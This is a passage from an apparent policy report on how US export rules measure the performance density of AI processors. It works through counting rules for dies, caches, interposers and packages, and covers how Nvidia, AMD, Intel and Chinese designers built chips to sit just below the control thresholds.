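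"All die area" means the whole piece of silicon, out to its edges. Only part of a processor's die does arithmetic. The rest holds control circuits, links to other components and caches, which are small, fast memories that keep data close to the arithmetic units. All of it counts, so the exporter doesn't have to work out which parts do what.

"Logic dies" leaves out memory dies, but the rule does not define the term, and neither did BIS's *Part 772*, the list of definitions in the export regulations, as of 11 August 2026. The term clearly covers a die that multiplies matrices and excludes a die of ordinary working memory (DRAM). Most of the hard cases are dies that neither multiply matrices nor serve as working memory, or that do some of both.

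Under the last phrase, whether a die's area counts depends on the shape of its transistors, not the name of its node. BIS uses a broader test for some of its other controls. Part 772 defines a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of 16/14 nm or less. A planar die from a 14 nm process would meet that definition, but its area would not count towards performance density.

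BIS explained parts of the definition twice in late 2023. According to CSET, Kendler said at a briefing on 6 November that exporters should count the entire area of non-planar logic dies, including caches, but leave out separate memory stacks. BIS then answered written questions in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), dated 29 December. One questioner noted that the die size on a maker's specification sheet might not be the area the rule means, and asked whether to subtract SRAM, the type of memory used in caches. BIS replied that exporters should count "the whole nonseparable logic die", including SRAM.

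These answers carry less weight than the rule. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes them as informative but not binding. It advises companies that intend to rely on an answer to confirm it with BIS by applying for a licence or asking for an advisory opinion. An advisory opinion isn't strictly binding either, but it records BIS's official position.

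### Which silicon counts

Some answers follow directly from the rule's text. Others exist only as BIS guidance, and a few questions remain open.

| Silicon in the package | Does its area count? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die with non-planar transistors | Yes | Rule text |
| Cache on that die | Yes | Rule text, confirmed in guidance |
| Disabled circuits on that die | Yes | Rule text |
| Input/output die, non-planar | Probably | Unsettled, because "logic die" has no definition |
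| Input/output die, planar | No | Rule text, confirmed in guidance |
| Passive interposer | No | Rule text, by implication |
| Logic dies stacked on one another | Yes, every level | Guidance |
| Separate cache die, non-planar | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Memory dies in an HBM stack | No | Rule text, confirmed in guidance |
| HBM base die on a non-planar logic process | Probably not | Unsettled |

Chip makers often switch off faulty or surplus parts of a die so that they can still sell it. BIS has not discussed disabled circuits by name, but the phrase "all die area" leaves little doubt that they count. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and the version in the examples here has 132 of them working, but all 814 mm² count. The A30 has only 56 of the 128 blocks on its die working, and its density would be well above 3.2 if exporters had to leave out the idle blocks. Designers can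 therefore lower a chip's density as well as its TPP by switching circuits off.

An input/output (I/O) die connects the compute dies to memory and the rest of the system. It does no matrix arithmetic, so it adds area without adding TPP. Manufacturers often make it on an older process than the compute dies because its circuits gain less from smaller transistors. *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs*, an article by the chip-design software maker Synopsys, describes products that increasingly combine planar, FinFET and gate-all-around dies.

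BIS wrote that exporters should leave planar chiplets out of the calculation, so planar I/O dies clearly don't count toward die area. For a FinFET I/O die, the exporter has to decide whether it is a logic die. It probably is, because routing data is digital work and BIS described a chiplet broadly, as a small integrated circuit with "a well-defined subset of functionality". But much of an I/O die may consist of analogue circuits that drive signals off the package, and a strict reader could deny that these are logic.

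The process used for a secondary die can therefore decide whether a product falls under .a or .b. Suppose the product with a TPP of 3,500 and a 500 mm² compute die also has a 100 mm² I/O die. If the I/O die has FinFET transistors and counts as logic, the density is 5.8 and the product is in .b. If the designer uses a planar process for the same I/O die, the density is 7.0 and the product is in .a, although the customer would hardly notice the difference. Excluding planar dies prevents designers from lowering the density by adding cheap, old silicon.

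A passive interposer contains wiring but no transistors. It can be larger than all the logic dies combined, because it also has to fit under the memory stacks. Its area doesn't count, since it neither computes nor comes from a process with non-planar transistors. An active interposer does contain transistors, so the exporter has to check what it does and how it was made, as with any other die.

### Dies on top of other dies

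When logic dies are stacked, an exporter could take "area" to mean the combined area of all the dies or only the footprint of the stack. Such stacking is no longer unusual. *Intel Delivers Cutting-Edge Process Technologies to the Data Center with Intel 18A* (Ranade, Pant and colleagues, 2024) lists a bonding method for stacking active chips directly on one another among the technologies in a server processor.

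In response to a question about vertical structures, BIS said that when logic is stacked on logic, exporters should count the area of every level rather than only the largest. For example, two 300 mm² compute dies with a combined TPP of 3,500 have a performance density of 5.8 whether they are stacked or side by side. Counting only the largest level of the stack would give 11.7 and put them in 3A090.a.

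Counting the area of every die in a stack, rather than the stack's footprint, fits the purpose of the ratio. A buyer pays for silicon by the square millimetre whether or not the dies are stacked, and a designer gains nothing under the rule by rearranging them. BIS does use the footprint to measure memory density, however. Part 772 defines the density of a DRAM stack as its capacity divided by the footprint of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one, so adding levels raises the density. BIS has not explained the difference, and a company that uses one definition's method for the other will get the wrong answer.

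Separate cache dies are harder to classify. AMD sells processors with an extra die of SRAM bonded to the processor die, which enlarges the cache without enlarging the processor die. The extra die has FinFET transistors and does the same job as cache on the main die, which counts toward die area. But it is a separate piece of silicon that only stores data. BIS told exporters to include SRAM "on the logic die" and to leave out HBM because it is memory, not logic, a reason that would also exclude a cache die.

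The wording seems to favour leaving out the area of a separate cache die, though BIS could reasonably decide otherwise. If cache dies do not count, moving cache off the main die raises a product's density even when its performance stays the same. A 600 mm² die with a TPP of 3,300 has a density of 5.5 and is in .b. If the designer moves 150 mm² of cache to a second die, the remaining 450 mm² has a density of 7.3 and the product is in .a. An exporter with such a product would be wise to calculate the density with and without the cache die and apply for a licence if either result requires one.

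### The base die under a memory stack

An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Engineers often call the base die the "logic die", which can confuse people applying this rule. Memory makers used to build base dies on their own memory processes, so there was little reason to count them. For the HBM4 generation, SK Hynix and Samsung moved to FinFET logic processes. These newer base dies route data and have non-planar transistors, so they fit the wording of the 2023 definition fairly well.

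BIS's guidance suggests the opposite. BIS wrote that for HBM "all this area should be excluded", which on its face covers the whole stack, including the base die. But it gave that answer in 2023, before HBM4, and described HBM simply as an interface for stacked DRAM, without mentioning base dies.

Base dies are large enough to affect a product's classification. If one measures about 120 mm², counting it would move the product with a TPP of 3,500 from .a to .b. Eight would add 960 mm², more than the largest die that one exposure can print. Designers could then lower a processor's performance density by attaching more memory, even though more memory makes it better at running large language models. That perverse result and the guidance are good reasons to leave base dies out until BIS decides otherwise.

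Base dies may also come to include arithmetic units. Note 1 to 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 text lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that the entry covers, and the TPP formula adds up all processing units on the integrated circuit, wherever they are. The base die's operations would therefore count towards the TPP. An exporter who left out its area as memory would then be including its operations in the TPP but not its area in the die area that the TPP is divided by.

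### AMD's MI300X

The MI300X, an AI processor that AMD launched in December 2023, combines most of these cases. It has eight compute dies, two on each of four base dies. The base dies contain a 256-megabyte cache, the memory controllers and the links to other chips. Eight HBM stacks sit beside the base dies, and a passive interposer lies underneath. TSMC makes the compute dies on a 5 nm process and the base dies on a 6 nm process, both with FinFET transistors.

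AMD rates the chip at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919. The die sizes are less certain. Widely quoted estimates are about 115 mm² for each compute die and about 370 mm² for each base die, but an exporter would need AMD's own measurements.

| What the exporter counts | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies only | 8 × 115 = 920 | 22.7 |
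| Footprint of the stacked logic | 4 × 370 = 1,480 | 14.1 |
| Compute dies and base dies | 920 + 1,480 = 2,400 | 8.7 |

The figure of 8.7 best fits BIS's guidance, which counts every level of stacked logic. The base dies count because they route data and have non-planar transistors. They also contain cache, but exporters count the whole area of a logic die. If the total area were off by up to 5 per cent, the result would still be between 8.3 and 9.2.

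None of this affects the MI300X's classification, since a TPP of 20,919 puts it in .a at any density. It would matter for a smaller related product. Suppose AMD made one with one base die and two compute dies, and slowed it to a TPP of 3,000. If only the compute dies count, the density is 3,000 ÷ 230, or 13.0, and the product is in .a. If the base die counts too, the density is 3,000 ÷ 600, or 5.0, and the product is in .b.

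The H100's density of 19.4 is based on its full 814 mm² die, which holds its cache, memory controllers and links as well as its arithmetic units. The comparable figure for the MI300X is 8.7, less than half the H100's. Using 22.7 instead would make the MI300X look denser than the H100, because that figure leaves out the area of the cache, memory controllers and links.

### Processors with only planar transistors

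If every die in a processor has planar transistors, the processor's applicable die area is zero, so its performance density (TPP divided by that area) is undefined. The 2023 text contains no instruction for this case. The gap matters only for processors with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, where the result depends on performance density.

The most natural reading is that 3A090 does not cover a chip without a density, because such a chip cannot have "a density of 5.92 or more", or of any other amount. One could argue instead that a planar chip should count as extremely dense, since the ratio grows without limit as the counted area shrinks towards zero. But that would contradict the purpose of the policy, because CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, and planar chips are the least advanced.

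Planar processors can reach this range, at least when a designer combines several dies. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a planar 28 nm chip first used in 2015, could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 736, on a die of at most about 331 mm². Three such dies in one package would have a TPP of 2,208 and no applicable area. If their real area of about 993 mm² counted, the performance density would be 2.2, and the package would still be outside 3A090.

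The two methods give different results for a package with four dies, which would have a TPP of 2,944. Its density on the real area would be 2.2, which would put it in .b. Under the actual definition it has no density, so it probably needs no licence under the entry. The same is true of packages with up to six dies, which would have a TPP of 4,416. A seventh die would take the TPP past 4,800 and put the package in .a.

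In a package that mixes planar and non-planar dies, the TPP formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule counts every processing unit, but the area includes only non-planar logic dies. Suppose a designer adds a 100 mm² FinFET I/O die to the package of three planar processors. If the I/O die counts as logic, the applicable area rises from zero to 100 mm² and the density becomes 2,208 ÷ 100, or 22.1. This would move the package from outside 3A090 to its most restricted paragraph, even though the added die does no arithmetic. Making the I/O die on a planar process would keep the package outside 3A090.

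BIS probably did not intend this mismatch, and could avoid it by counting only the TPP of non-planar dies when calculating density, while keeping the full TPP for the other limits. The matter has not been urgent because few companies would build a large AI processor from planar dies today. It could become more urgent if buyers who cannot get newer chips turn to older factories.

### Is the package the unit, or the board?

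All of these calculations assume that the exporter knows where the product ends. The limits in 3A090 apply to an "integrated circuit", and adding more dies to the unit raises its TPP. If two identical chips each have performance T and area A, together they have a TPP of 2T and a density of

2T ÷ 2A = T/A

Adding up identical chips reverses the splitting calculation. The density stays the same no matter how many chips the exporter adds, but the total TPP may cross one of the limits. If an exporter had to treat everything on a card as one unit, two chips that individually fall outside 3A090 would be affected as follows.

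| Chips on one card | Combined TPP | Combined area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | Outside 3A090 |
| Two L2s | 3,088 | 588 | 5.25 | .b |
| Four L2s | 6,176 | 1,176 | 5.25 | .a |
| One V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | Outside 3A090 |
| Two V100s | 4,000 | 1,630 | 2.45 | .b |
| Three V100s | 6,000 | 2,445 | 2.45 | .a |

Several dies inside one package should clearly be counted together. Part 772 has no general definition of an integrated circuit, but it defines several types. In a multichip integrated circuit, two or more single-die circuits share a substrate. A three-dimensional integrated circuit is a group of dies with vertical connections that pass through a die or an interposer, which describes the MI300X well. In its guidance, BIS also tells exporters to add the areas of the logic chiplets "within the package", which would make little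 sense if each chiplet had to pass or fail alone.

(A chiplet can still be a unit of its own before it goes into a package. If a company exported one bare compute die from an MI300X, it would be shipping a chip with a TPP of about 2,615 and a density of 22.7, which is in .a. A base die alone has next to no TPP and would fall outside the entry.)

CSET goes further and advises adding up all the chips on a circuit board. It reasons that the regulations define integrated circuits so broadly that several separate packages on one board count as a single integrated circuit.

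The definitions in Part 772 offer some support for treating a card with two processors as a multichip integrated circuit. They define a substrate as a sheet of base material that can hold integrated circuits, with or without a wiring pattern, and a printed circuit board fits that description. The card could therefore qualify if soldering a packaged chip to a board counts as bonding a circuit to a substrate.

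But the definition of a multichip integrated circuit refers to "monolithic" circuits, each on a single piece of semiconductor material, while the parts on a card are finished packages. An A100 package already contains a logic die and several memory stacks, so two A100s on a card are not two monolithic circuits. The definition of a hybrid integrated circuit is broader, but it requires at least one device without its own casing, which most cards would lack. It also requires that the whole cannot normally be taken apart.

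Part 772 also defines an "electronic assembly", which most people would call a card. It is a group of components, including integrated circuits, that work together, can be replaced as a unit and can normally be taken apart. There would be little reason to define this term separately if a board full of chips were itself an integrated circuit.

### What entry 4A090 adds

The companion entry for computers, 4A090, supports the same reading. In its December 2023 answers, BIS told exporters to check computers, assemblies and other parts that contain integrated circuits, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090.b. The exporter should apparently check each integrated circuit on the board against those limits, because the limits in 3A090 apply to integrated circuits, although "any of which" could grammatically refer to the computers and assemblies.

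Later documents support this. In its 2024 corrections, BIS gave the example of a computer that faces the extra controls if it contains an integrated circuit specified in 3A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) groups 4A090.a with the other items "containing such '.a' ICs". In both, the larger product takes its classification from the integrated circuit inside it. Neither document adds up chips that are individually below the limits.

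The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used the package as the boundary in its January 2025 rule, which it said was meant to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with the controls. Under that rule, Part 772 now defines a transistor count that adds up the advanced logic dies "within the final package". This is weaker evidence, because the companies concerned make packages, not boards. But it shows that BIS can define the boundary precisely, and 3A090 would be clearer if BIS had done so there.

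CSET's reading arguably serves the policy against splitting better, because a card with four L2s is the kind of substitute for a restricted chip that BIS wanted to stop. But counting all the chips on a board together would also restrict old chips that the density limits leave unrestricted. Exporting a card with two V100s to China would require a notice, and a card with three would require a full licence. A seller could avoid both requirements by shipping the same chips on separate cards, which the buyer could plug into one server.

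The package is therefore the more likely unit, though this isn't explicit in 3A090 or BIS's published answers. A cautious exporter of a multi-chip card would also calculate the totals for the board, and ask BIS for an opinion if those totals cross a limit. The choice of unit affects how easily a supplier can use the gap below a TPP of 1,600. If CSET is right that the board is the unit, a supplier has to put ten L2s on ten separate boards to match an H100. If the package is the unit, all ten can share one board, with shorter links between them, and neither 3A090 nor 4A090 would cover the result.

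## Designing chips to have low density

Chip designers normally try to get as much computing as they can from each square millimetre, because factories charge by the wafer and smaller dies mean more chips per wafer. A company that wants to keep a fast chip outside 3A090 has to spread its computing over more area instead. *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), August Ning's doctoral thesis, says the current rules seem counterintuitive given how architects usually design chips.

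Suppose a designer wants a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,390, just below the point where the lower density cutoff falls from 3.2 to 1.6. A slice of an H100 with that much performance would measure about 123 mm². The new chip has to measure at least 747 mm² to keep its density below 3.2, so about 620 mm² of its silicon must not add to the TPP. The designer can fill that area with switched-off or slowed arithmetic units, cache and data links, or the larger transistors of an older process, and can also put some of it on separate dies.

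### Switching off or slowing the arithmetic

The easiest way to lower a chip's performance density is to disable part of an existing chip, since disabled circuits still count toward die area. The company needs no new design or masks (the patterned plates a factory uses to print a circuit), and it can sell the same die at full speed elsewhere.

Selling faulty dies as cut-down models probably doesn't save much money for a chip like the H100. If a factory leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a common assumption for a mature process, an 814 mm² die has 0.8 defects on average and about 44 per cent of the dies have none. Nvidia already sells H100s with 12 of their 144 processing blocks switched off, so a die with one or two bad blocks can still become an H100. Only badly damaged or unusually slow dies have to be sold as cut-down models. Most of the others that Nvidia sells this way could have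 been H100s.

Disabled circuits use little power, although they leak some current unless the designer can cut off their supply. Slowing the circuits can save more. A circuit's switching power is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, and slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Doubling the number of arithmetic units and halving their speed keeps TPP the same on nearly twice the area. If the voltage can then fall by 20 per cent, the units use 36 per cent less switching power (1 − 0.8²). Some low-density designs are therefore more efficient to run, though they cost more to make.

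Neither method makes the chip faster, but neither changes its memory or its links to other chips, which matter more than arithmetic for some work. When a language model decodes, or produces its answer one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. According to *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of inference chip, the H100 and the MI300X allot only 30 to 40 per cent of the system's design power to their memory interfaces, and much of the rest therefore goes unused during decoding. A designer who removes arithmetic units from such a chip is removing units that are often idle during decoding.

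### Adding cache and data links

Cache counts toward die area but adds nothing to TPP. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), putting more memory on the die reduces traffic to external memory, which can raise performance per watt, but it also makes the die bigger and may limit the clock speed.

AMD's separate cache dies hold a megabyte in roughly 0.6 mm². At that rate, the designer with 620 mm² to fill could add about a gigabyte of cache, 20 times the H100's main cache of 50 megabytes. This would reduce yield only slightly, because memory arrays have spare rows and columns that the factory can substitute for faulty ones.

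A gigabyte of cache would help with prefill, when the chip reads a whole prompt and uses each weight many times, but it would do little for decoding. To produce one token for one user, a conventional model has to read nearly all the weights it uses, so a cache that holds 1 per cent of them saves about 1 per cent of the memory traffic. The cache also increases power use. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated language models on chips with different amounts of on-chip memory. It found that the amount of on-chip memory largely determined total energy use in both phases, and that larger buffers significantly increased static energy, which a circuit uses even when idle.

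A few companies avoid outside memory. *RPU* mentions Cerebras and Groq, whose chips use SRAM, the fast memory found in caches, as their main memory. But *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) estimates that serving a large model takes hundreds of gigabytes per server, so a buyer would need hundreds of our one-gigabyte chips to hold one copy. Those chips would also have to synchronise in about a millionth of a second, or the speed of their memory would be wasted. The same study concludes that designs based on DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, have a fundamental advantage in throughput per dollar and per watt.

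More bandwidth to outside memory would improve a language model's performance more than extra cache would, but a designer can't get it simply by making the die bigger. Each HBM stack needs a dense row of connections along the die's edge, so memory bandwidth grows with the perimeter rather than the area, as *RPU* explains. Four square dies of 204 mm² have twice the total edge length of one square die of 814 mm², which is a reason to divide the extra silicon among several dies.

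### Using an older process

The same circuits take up more area on an older process, which lowers their performance density. Nvidia's V100, made on TSMC's 12 nm process, has a performance density of 2.45, even though Nvidia designed it in 2017 to be as fast as possible. A company could make a similar chip today and keep it outside 3A090 without disabling any part of it.

Wafers for older processes are much cheaper. CSET estimated in 2020 that TSMC's customers paid about $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer and about $4,000 for one at 16 or 12 nm. Yields are also good because the older processes are mature. However, the company would have to pay for a new design, and the chip would be slow even at full speed, so the company could not sell a faster version in other markets.

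Chips made on old processes use more energy for each operation because their transistors are larger, but this matters less than one would expect under the export limits. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip, draws up to 300 watts for a TPP of 2,000, or 6.7 TPP per watt. The H20, which is made on a much newer process but has most of its arithmetic capacity removed, gets 5.9. A 12 nm chip with the H20's memory would lose this lead, because that memory is more than four times as fast as the V100's and uses much of the H20's power. Still, a new process helps much less than usual when the rule caps arithmetic at such a low level.

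A designer can also choose a process that is too old. Transistors at 28 nm are planar, and planar silicon does not count towards applicable die area.

### Adding dies that do little computing

The designer can instead keep the compute die small and add other non-planar logic dies to the package for input and output, caches or memory controllers. These extra dies can be made on a cheaper process than the compute die, and small dies are less likely to contain a defect, but more of the cost then comes from packaging. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* lists advanced packaging and HBM among the largest costs of a data-centre processor.

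Adding die area is the only way to keep a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more outside 3A090. Small additions don't help, because a chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs at least 1,500 mm². A company that starts from an 814 mm² die therefore has to add nearly 700 mm² of logic to reach that TPP. After that, each additional 100 mm² allows another 160 TPP.

AMD's MI300X already has that much silicon. Its compute dies and base dies have a combined area usually estimated at about 2,400 mm², so a performance density of 1.6 corresponds to a TPP of 3,840. If AMD slowed the chip to just below that TPP, the chip would apparently need no licence under 3A090, assuming that the base dies count as logic. It would lose more than four fifths of its original performance but keep all eight of its HBM stacks, and it would still have 60 per cent more computing power than any single-die chip can have without being covered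 by 3A090.

Dies that do nothing probably would not count toward the die area used to calculate performance density, since a blank piece of FinFET silicon neither computes nor routes data. A company would also have little reason to add them, because the same area could hold useful links.

### Nvidia's H20, L20 and L2

In November 2023, weeks after BIS published the density rule, Tom's Hardware reported the specifications of three Nvidia data-centre products for China. Nvidia had made all three by disabling parts of dies it already sold.

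| | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | GH100, as in the H100 | AD102, as in the RTX 4090 | AD104, as in the L4 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 609 | 294 |
| 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | 296 | 239 | 193 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Performance density | 2.91 | 3.14 | 5.25 |
| TPP of the faster product on the same die | 15,832 | 5,280 | 1,936 |
| Share of that TPP kept | 15% | 36% | 80% |
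| Memory | 96 GB | 48 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 864 | 300 |

Each product is just under a different limit. For the H20, that limit is a TPP of 2,400, where the density cutoff falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below that limit. Its density is 9 per cent below 3.2, and at a density of 3.2 its 814 mm² die would have a TPP of about 2,600.

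The L20's smaller die reaches the density cutoff first. With an area of 609 mm², the density limit of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of 1,949, and the L20's TPP is 1.9 per cent below that. The L2's die is too small to keep the chip under the density limit, so Nvidia set its TPP 3.5 per cent below the floor of 1,600.

Nvidia designed the H20 cautiously. With a TPP just under 4,800, the same die would have a density of 5.90, barely below the 5.92 cutoff, and would fall in paragraph .b. Nvidia could then have sold a chip twice as fast in China after giving BIS 25 days' notice. It gave up half of the possible performance, presumably because it preferred a product that BIS could not stop by objecting to a notice.

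The specifications also suggest how Nvidia made the cuts. The H20 is rated at 44 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about two thirds of the H100's 67 trillion. Its matrix units, which do most of the computation in a neural network, run at only 15 per cent of the speed of the H100's. Switching off whole processing blocks would have reduced both speeds by the same proportion, so Nvidia must have slowed the matrix units as well.

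Nvidia also cut the H20's 64-bit arithmetic to 1 trillion operations per second. The H100's matrix units perform 67 trillion, which gives a TPP of 67 × 64 = 4,288. Exporters have to use the format that gives the highest TPP, so keeping the H100's rate would have put the H20 in paragraph .b however slow it was at 8 and 16 bits. The cut removed almost all of the 64-bit performance that physicists and climate modellers rely on, although the rule is about AI.

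The H20 matches or exceeds the H100 in several features that 3A090 does not limit. It has 60 megabytes of main cache to the H100's 50, 96 gigabytes of memory to its 80, and a fifth more memory bandwidth. Its connection to other chips runs at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and above the 2022 rule's limit of 600. These features favour inference, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, rates the H20 about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference.

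### What it costs to match an H100

A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s (15,832 ÷ 2,368) to match the TPP of one H100. Together they contain about 5,440 mm² of logic silicon (6.7 × 814 mm²). The same calculation for the other products, with the V100 for comparison, gives the following results.

| Chip | Number needed | Logic silicon (mm²) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 814 | 700 |
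| H20 | 6.7 | 5,440 | 2,670 |
| L20 | 8.3 | 5,040 | 2,280 |
| L2 | 10.3 | 3,010 | Not announced |
| V100 | 7.9 | 6,450 | 2,380 |

The L2 needs the least silicon of the four substitutes because no density limit applies below a TPP of 1,600, but its memory and connections are slow.

The extra silicon is a small part of the cost. A wafer has room for about 63 dies of 814 mm², so at CSET's wafer price each die costs about $270 before losses to defects. The silicon for 6.7 H20s, which together match the TPP of one H100, would cost about $1,800. IFP valued 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 at more than $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, 6.7 H20s would cost about $82,000, while an H100 has typically sold for $25,000 to $30,000.

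Part of the extra cost goes toward more memory and bandwidth. The 6.7 H20s have a total of 642 gigabytes of memory and 26.7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, eight times as much of each as an H100. That may well be useful to a buyer who wants to run large models, but one who wants to train them pays about three times as much for the same computing power and nearly four times as much for electricity.

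Limited manufacturing capacity may matter more than the price of a wafer. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast companies can add computing power, since new factories take years to build. A wafer of H100 dies sold as H20s provides the TPP of about nine H100s instead of 63. IFP argued in 2025 that each H20 order takes up capacity that could make faster chips for American and allied buyers. This argument is strong for the H20, which uses the same wafers and advanced packaging as the H100, but it would be much weaker for a compliant chip made at 12 nm with ordinary memory.

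The penalty also grows over time, because the cutoffs are fixed and the best chips keep improving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. It put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips before the policy changes of January 2026 at 23.6 times, which is also the ratio of the B300's TPP, about 56,000, to the H20's. Matching a B300, whose two dies total about 1,600 mm², would take about 19,200 mm² of H20 silicon. The penalty in silicon has thus grown from less than seven times to about twelve, although part of the increase comes from a 4-bit number format that the H20 doesn't support.

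### How many H20s Nvidia sold

IFP estimates that China had roughly a million H20s by early 2025. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in TPP, and the new orders would have added the equivalent of nearly 195,000 more. In memory bandwidth, a million H20s equal about 1.2 million H100s. Which measure better reflects the size of the loophole depends on what buyers use the chips for.

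Nvidia never delivered all of that order on schedule, because in April 2025 the US government told it that H20s for China needed a licence after all. In September 2025, after Washington had indicated that it would grant licences, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected Nvidia to sell at least its existing stock of H20s and of the H20E, a version with more memory. They estimated that stock at several hundred thousand chips. According to IFP, Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Patel and colleagues attributed the fall in orders to government pressure, not to a loss of interest among Chinese companies, and predicted that it would end once Huawei ran short of high-bandwidth memory.

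Nvidia ignored the density cutoffs in its next proposal for China, the B30A. Patel and colleagues reported that the chip could have more than ten times the H20's computing power, far above the threshold, and half the performance of the B300 at half the price. A buyer could use two B30As in place of one B300. Nvidia could sell the B30A in China only with the government's permission.

### AMD, Intel and Chinese designers

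AMD had less success than Nvidia. It designed the MI309, a slower variant of the MI300X, for China, but in early 2024 US officials reportedly told AMD that the chip was still powerful enough to need a licence. AMD has not published the MI309's performance or die area, so outsiders cannot calculate its density. If it used all of the MI300X's logic silicon, its TPP limit would have been about 3,840, as calculated above.

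Intel planned two Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 processor in 2024. The full chip does 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 29,360, so Intel would have had to remove about 84 per cent of its performance to get below 4,800 and 92 per cent to get below 2,400. Like Nvidia, Intel kept the memory unchanged, at 128 gigabytes and 3.7 terabytes per second. It cut the main module's power rating from 900 watts to 450. Power fell by much less than performance must have, as with the H20, because the memory and links use as much power as before.

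Chinese companies also design to the American limits, because the most advanced factories they can hire are abroad and the controls cover chips that those factories make with American equipment. They did so before the rules included density. A month after the first version of 3A090, Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed To Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022) reported that Biren, a Shanghai company, had lowered the advertised transfer rate of its BR100 processor from 640 gigabytes per second to 576, just under the limit of 600 at the time.

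After October 2023, slowing a chip's connection was no longer enough to avoid the controls. According to press reports in June 2024, two other Shanghai designers, MetaX and Enflame, sent TSMC downgraded designs in late 2023 so that it could keep making their chips. The density cutoffs are harsher for such companies than for Nvidia, because a Chinese company that depends on TSMC can sell only the slow version of its chip, while Nvidia can also sell a full-speed version of the same die to the rest of the world and spread the design cost over both.

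### Ning and Wentzlaff's search for compliant designs

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all started from chips they had designed for other customers. A company that designed for the limits from the beginning could do better, and Ning and Wentzlaff studied this approach in 2025. They identified the features of a chip that the sanctions limit, which are its TPP, its performance density and the bandwidth of its links to other devices, and then varied the others.

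The best of the compliant designs ran language models faster than a restricted chip, and the 27 per cent gain at decoding is plausible. If a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, its speed is roughly its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model, and 3A090 does not limit memory bandwidth. Raising bandwidth by 27 per cent therefore produces tokens about 27 per cent faster. The designer may have to give up some arithmetic capacity in exchange, but decoding uses little of it.

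The 4 per cent gain at prefill is more surprising, because prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, which the rules do limit. But TPP measures only a chip's theoretical peak, which no real chip reaches. A compliant design with a TPP of 4,799 has a peak about 4 per cent below the A100's 4,992. To finish a prompt 4 per cent sooner than the A100, it has to keep its arithmetic units about 8 per cent busier (1.04 × 4,992 ÷ 4,799), which larger buffers or a better arrangement of the units could plausibly achieve.

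Nothing like this could close the gap to an H100. Even a chip with a TPP of 4,800 running constantly at its peak would only match an H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak, and H100s generally do better than that on long prompts. The restricted chip in the comparison was therefore probably close to the A100. The study is good evidence that a compliant chip can equal one that was only slightly over the limit, and at decoding it may equal much faster ones. The study does not show that designers can meet density limits without losing prefill performance.

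Under the 2023 rule, a single die that needs no licence must have a TPP below 2,400. Such a die could match an A100 at prefill only if it ran at its peak while the A100 ran at less than half of its own. Anyone who wants fast prefill without a licence therefore has to pay for the area of several large dies.

Ning and Wentzlaff also proposed writing the limits differently, in what they call an architecture-first approach. Regulators would look at how the parts of a chip determine its speed on the work that concerns them, and would limit those parts together with its peak arithmetic. Among the chips Ning and Wentzlaff modelled, those with about the same theoretical computing power ran a language model at widely different speeds. In the best case, adding well-chosen architectural limits made this spread 42.4 times narrower. Chips on the same side of a line would then perform more alike, so a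 regulator could restrict fast ones without also catching so many slow ones.

The present exemption for gaming chips depends partly on how the maker markets a card. Ning and Wentzlaff showed how a policy could instead exempt chips with a gaming architecture that is inherently poor at AI.

The weakness of any such scheme is that designers would fit their chips to the new limits as carefully as they did to the old ones. Nvidia slowed the links when the rule limited links, and it placed three products within 4 per cent of three different cutoffs when the rule limited TPP and density. The best protection is to limit something that buyers cannot do without. Engineers can still train a model on chips with slow links by dividing the work differently, but they can do much less about memory that is too slow for decoding. An architectural limit also depends on the workloads it was designed around.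 Ning and Wentzlaff's results are for language-model inference, and a limit tuned to that might not suit the next important kind of model.

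## How well area stands in for capability

Density limits work as intended only if dense chips are the ones that AI developers most want. CSET argued in 2023 that they are. Better designs and manufacturing processes generally let a chip do more operations per second in less area, which usually saves energy and makes large models cheaper to train. CSET therefore treats density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is.

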